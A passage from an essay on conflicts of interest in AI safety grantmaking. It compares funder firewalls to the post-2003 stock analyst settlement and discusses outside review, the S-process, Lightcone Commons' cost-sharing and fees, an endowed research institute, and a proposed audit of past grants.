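The settlement covered only 12 banks, so researchers could compare them with banks subject only to the industry-wide rules. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes such a study, which Larocque and two coauthors carried out with recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured an analyst's optimism as the gap between her recommendation and the median for the same stock. They then compared analysts whose banks did business with the company to those whose banks did not.

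Before the settlement, analysts with a business tie were more optimistic at both groups of banks. Afterward, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks. The bias that lingered at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Newly hired analysts showed none, which suggests that the banks had changed their culture, hiring or training.

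This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of firewalls, because Sarbanes-Oxley required separation at the other banks too. The 12 banks had also paid large fines and accepted extra duties, and regulators had not picked them at random. Larocque thinks the punishment gave them more to lose from biased research. An AI safety funder whose firewall nobody enforces is more like the other banks.

Even the punished banks did not always follow the rules. In 2010, the retailer Toys"R"Us invited ten banks, seven of which had been part of the settlement, to compete for roles in a planned share offering. It asked to hear from each bank's analyst separately, to check that the analyst and the bankers agreed on the company's value. FINRA, which regulates US securities firms, fined the ten banks a total of $43.5 million for using their analysts to win the business and for offering favorable research. The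 banks neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the offering never took place. An AI company could apply similar pressure by asking several evaluators for their early impressions of its model before choosing which one to hire.

Bias can also move to a relationship that the rules don't cover. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who covered banks that might later employ them. An analyst's first earnings forecast of the year for a possible future employer tended to be more optimistic than other analysts' forecasts, and the last one more pessimistic. A pessimistic final forecast helps the bank because it is easy to beat. The pattern became stronger after the settlement.

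### What the settlement cost

The reforms cut analysts' pay, because much of it had come from deals, and many of the best analysts left. For the years 1995 to 2007, Li and colleagues studied "star" analysts, whom institutional investors had voted the best in their industries.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment banks' star analysts who left this kind of research | 5.1% | 11.8% |
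| Departing stars who joined hedge funds and similar investors | 24.1% | 31.1% |
| Median analyst bonus at one large bank, in 2005 dollars | $940,007 (2001) | $450,000 (2005) |

Share prices had responded more to the departing star analysts' research than to their replacements' research, so ordinary investors probably lost some useful information. The stock market crash alone is unlikely to explain the departures, because stars at firms with little or no investment banking did not leave more often.

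*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common but less informative. Recommendations became less biased but, according to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, also less informative overall. One reason may be that advice to sell had been a strong signal when it was rare. Many firms also replaced a five-grade rating system with three grades, which gave analysts fewer ways to distinguish between stocks.

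The settlement may now be over, because in December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to end the banks' remaining duties, subject to court approval (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The SEC noted that FINRA had adopted a general rule on analysts' conflicts in 2015. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025) called the old requirements "outdated and costly" and expected more research to become available. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, also supported the decision in *Time to Move On*, though he was partly judging his own organization's rule. Larocque's data end in 2009, so they can't be used to tell whether the newer rule is enough. Repeating her comparison on recommendations made without the settlement would help to answer that question.

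### Why research funding is different

Stock analysts' errors show up fairly soon in share prices and company earnings, but an alignment grant may have no clear result for years. A funder therefore couldn't easily tell whether a firewall had made its grant decisions better or worse.

The conflicts of interest also differ. A bank wanted its analysts to favor its clients, whereas a funder with a research team may judge competitors too harshly or favor its own approach. Much of the analysts' bias was financial, so changing their pay helped, but changing a grantmaker's pay would not make her less attached to an idea.

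Finally, the 12 banks could replace their analysts. AI safety has few experienced grantmakers, and many of their potential replacements work for the applicants. If a firewall made the job less interesting and a tenth of the grantmakers left, the loss of knowledge could easily outweigh the gain in fairness.

### Outside review

In outside review, people with no stake in the outcome check a decision before it takes effect, or the results afterward. This can reduce impaired objectivity in any function, including advice and recruitment, without excluding insiders. The Health Effects Institute's second committee reviews results this way. Coefficient Giving, where a typical grant needs only one approval besides the investigator's, could use outside review for its largest decisions.

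An organization can weaken such a review by choosing friendly reviewers or sending them only its better work. Reviewers may also go easy on an organization that could hire them again. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) therefore wants reviewers with no stake in the institution's survival or in the next evaluation contract. A funder could come close to this by letting its donors choose the reviewers and using each reviewer only once every few years.

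The main drawback of outside review is the time it takes, though it also exposes unpublished ideas to more people. If a review takes five hours and costs $1,000, it adds 5% to the cost of a $20,000 grant but 0.05% to that of a $2 million grant, so it makes sense to review every large grant and a random sample of small ones.

### Several funders and the S-process

Applicants have less to fear from one funder's bias if they can go to another. Having several funders, or several people who choose grants for one funder, mostly addresses the conflicts that come from concentrated funding. It does nothing to stop a funder from copying an applicant's idea, and may make copying more likely because more people read each application.

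The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses grants through the S-process. Its recommenders estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to a project. The first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher, for instance, and the next $50,000 for a less useful assistant. Recommenders and funders then discuss and adjust these estimates, and simulate where the money would go if the funders delegated different amounts to different recommenders. The funders can still make grants that the process did not endorse.

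According to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favors projects that excite at least one recommender over those that excite everyone. This helps unusual ideas, as ARPA-E's program directors did when they chose proposals that one reviewer championed.

Suppose a project is approved if it excites at least one recommender, and a good but strange project has a 30% chance of exciting any one of them. With three recommenders who judge independently, its chance of approval rises to 66%. If the three always agree, it stays at 30%. Adding independent recommenders also lets through more bad projects. A bad project with a 10% chance of exciting each recommender has a 27% chance of approval with three.

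### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, the platform where donors and evaluators meet, opened its first round in the summer of 2026, and the grants have since been decided. It uses technology from the S-process. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can do the same, or put evaluators in their list and let those evaluators choose.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round. Suppose funder A is giving away $6 million and funder B $2 million. A thinks a project should get up to $200,000, and B thinks it should get up to $300,000.

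| | A pays | B pays | Project gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $200,000, which both want to fund | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Next $100,000, which only B wants to fund | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

B can give more without A's agreement, but disagreement is expensive for B, the smaller funder. Here B gets $300,000 of research for $150,000. If A disliked the project, B would have to pay the full $300,000.

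B could also cheat. If it pretended to have no interest, A would pay the first $200,000 alone, and B could then give $100,000 privately. The project would still get $300,000, but B would save $50,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has taken part in SFF four times and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he praises SFF for shutting out people who try to game its process. The new platform will need to shut them out too. It lets funders respond to one another's changes and requires everyone to approve the final allocation, but donors can still hide plans to give privately later.

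The platform also has a good way to combine speed with later review. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project receives in the next round refills the budget. Someone whose choices the evaluators don't support will run out of money unless the funder steps in. There was no such check on the lawyers' special projects at the Council for Tobacco Research.

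### The 2% fee

If funders directed an entire $20 million round through the seven evaluators named for the first round, the evaluators' 2% would total $400,000, an average of about $57,000 each. The platform expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours each round.

The fee is the same whichever project an evaluator recommends, so it gives her no reason to favor one applicant over another of the same size. But it gives her a reason to want more money spent. If a funder plans to give $1 million on her advice and she says only $600,000 would be well spent, her fee falls from $20,000 to $12,000. She also has a reason to tell funders what they want to hear, because they decide how much money to entrust to her.

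The fee also discourages careful work on small grants. Twenty hours of investigation would earn $400 on a $20,000 grant and $40,000 on a $2 million one. This is awkward because the platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, thinks many of the most effective grants are small.

These incentives are limited because funders can read most evaluations before they commit money, and an evaluator who always wants to spend more may lose funders' trust. Still, it would be better to pay evaluators a fixed amount for each investigation, including those that end in a rejection, plus a smaller percentage. Fixed pay alone would reward evaluators whom no funder finds useful.

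Habryka has a further conflict of interest. He runs the platform, which takes a 3% fee, and he selects all the evaluators except those whom funders bring themselves. He is also an evaluator, so he competes for funders' money with people he selected. The launch announcement doesn't restrict which organizations evaluators may recommend and has no rule for evaluators with ties to an applicant, so an evaluator could apparently recommend her own employer. Funders might notice, but they shouldn't have to check where every evaluator works.

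### Are the selectors independent?

Two of the first seven evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A third, Caleb Parikh, heads two of the participating funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. A fourth works for Epoch AI, a Coefficient Giving grantee. Other funders want some of the same people to choose grants. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a wish list from the funding platform Manifund, includes Habryka and Richard Ngo, whom Habryka hopes to recruit. Manifund says it wants people who would bring in other fields, countries and age groups.

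People from one network can still disagree sharply. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of SFF and the largest in Lightcone Commons' first round, has supported projects from longevity research to legal rights for rivers. SFF also changes its group of assessors regularly, so an applicant one group dislikes may do better with the next.

A shared network probably does more harm when evaluators judge people outside it. Seven evaluators who often disagree might still all overlook a good applicant none of them has heard of. In the earlier example, if the three recommenders shared a judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the strange project's chance would fall from 66% to 48%.

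The platform's design adds to the problem, since evaluators can see one another's funding orders by default. Debate may correct mistakes, but evaluators who see a respected colleague's ranking first will tend to move toward it. Evaluators could submit a private ranking before the debate and a public one after it. Funders would then know how much the evaluators had agreed independently. Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the platform could damage evaluators' "epistemic environment", presumably because applicants would treat them differently. He says this has not happened to him at SFF.

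The funders overlap as well. Tallinn planned to give $10 million in the first round if others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Together, these make up about 60% of the roughly $24 million on the tentative list. Moskovitz is also Coefficient Giving's main donor, and both men were early investors in Anthropic.

These alternatives are also small. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which ranks funders roughly by how much money they move each year, lists about $30 million for SFF, $20 million for Lightcone Commons and $1 billion for Coefficient Giving. A researcher who needs $100,000 can now apply to several funders, but an organization that needs $50 million cannot.

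### Guaranteed money and the right to publish

A contractual right to publish lets an organization release its current report, apart from any redactions, but the funder or client can still deny it the next grant or contract. To be protected against that loss, the organization needs money that nobody can take back.

Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes such an arrangement for a new institute on AI governance. AI companies would pay $250 million into an irrevocable endowment, which would support 14 resident scholars and a visiting program at about $12 million a year, or 4.8% of the fund. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. Trustees' terms would start at different times so that nobody could replace them all at once. The rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

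One precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta and has an irrevocable trust of $280 million. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though it still had funding, so Wallsten also wants the new body to be independent of any university.

Wallsten discusses several objections, mostly about whether anyone needs the institute:

- Regulation can entrench large companies, and its costs to innovation are uncertain.
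- Controlling AI development might require control over computing in general, which may be impossible.
- Existing models, such as aviation safety, might work well enough, or several smaller bodies might do better than one.
- AI may have no single well-defined problem for such an institute to solve.

He answers that these objections are about real risks, but that judging most of them requires the kind of research he proposes. If the institute proved unnecessary, the loss would be about $12 million a year, which he considers small compared with the harm of not having the research if it were needed. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that an endowment is the best way to pay for it.

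Wallsten also acknowledges that an endowment's founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the board and write the mandate, and that their preferences can last long after they leave. His timetable makes this worse. The institute would start with a smaller commitment and spend its first two years showing early research to possible donors while it raised the endowment, which would give it a strong reason not to upset the AI companies. Donors could avoid this by putting the full amount in a trust before the first scholar arrives, with a release date that doesn't depend on the research.

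An endowed institute is also hard to correct. It would struggle to meet Guston's accountability criterion, because neither governments nor donors could punish it for bad work. Wallsten wants outside reviews and says the institute should change or close if it has not informed any decision after five years. Someone would need the power to enforce this. The trust could require an outside panel to vote on closure every five years and name a different charity to receive the remaining money, so that the donors could not benefit from closing it.

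The design would be harder to use for alignment research. Wallsten's institute would study the incentives of companies and governments and would not need access to unreleased models. Alignment teams often need that access, and an AI company could still withhold it. An alignment team would also cost more. At the same 4.8%, a team that spends $50 million a year would need an endowment of over $1 billion.

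### An audit of past grants

None of these safeguards shows whether the grants were well chosen. Funders often cite success stories as evidence that they were. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the value of its program, because a small number of grants produce most of the benefit. In August 2023, for example, four Manifund grantmakers provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund points to Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient Giving as a sign of success. The early grant looks like a good choice, but a later grant from another funder in the same field is weak evidence that the research works. The story also leaves out the applicants that Manifund's grantmakers turned down.

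An audit could do better by looking at rejected and funded proposals together. For a fund of $30 million with 800 applications and 60 awards, it could work as follows:

1. The funder keeps a record of every project from first contact, including invited grants, urgent payments and its own research. The record contains the first draft, each reviewer's score, any declared ties and the decision. The application form explains that auditors may read it in confidence after two years.
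2. The donors appoint the auditors, pay them a fixed fee and guarantee their right to publish. Nobody who has applied to the fund in the past three years can take part, and auditors agree not to apply for the next three.
3. The auditors select all 60 funded proposals, the 60 rejected ones with the highest scores, and 60 others at random from the remaining rejections. They add the funder's in-house projects, written up on the same form.
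4. Two outside experts score each proposal without knowing who wrote it, what the funder decided or how the project turned out.
5. The auditors compare how often connected and unconnected applicants with similar outside scores received money, and how their funded projects turned out.
6. An independent team repeats ten funded experiments, chosen at random, using the original code and models.

At an hour per review, scoring the 180 proposals twice would take 360 hours. If experts cost $150 an hour, that comes to $54,000, or about 0.2% of the fund. Repeating the experiments would probably cost more, depending on how much computing they need.

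The scores for rejected proposals would show whether the funder had overlooked strong ones. Auditors could also check how the rejected projects turned out, but they should not simply compare those results with the results of funded projects, because the money itself helps a project succeed. The comparison between connected and unconnected grantees avoids this problem, since both groups received money.

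Including in-house projects in the outside review would let donors compare the funder's own research with the proposals it could have funded instead, which they can rarely do. If outside experts scored the in-house projects below the best rejected proposals, the funder would have to explain why it spent the money on its own work.

An audit of one round would reveal only severe favoritism. Suppose 80 of the 800 applicants have ties to the funder, and the funder approves about 7% of the others. Even with outside scores for all 800, the auditors could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 10 percentage points or more, meaning that connected applicants succeeded more than twice as often. To detect a 5-point difference, they would need roughly 540 applicants in each group, so several funders would have to pool their records or one funder would have to wait for several rounds. With only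 180 scored proposals, the first audit is better suited to finding individual mistakes than to measuring small biases.

A funder could also evade the audit by informally discouraging strangers before they apply, or by helping friends improve their proposals so that outside experts score them highly too. The records should therefore begin at first contact and include the first draft of each proposal. Experts in a small field will sometimes recognize an applicant's work even without a name, so they should report when they think they have.

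Before the audit begins, the funder should decide how it will respond to bad results. For example, it could promise that outsiders will score all applications from connected applicants in the next round if the audit finds that these applicants got more grants but their projects turned out worse.
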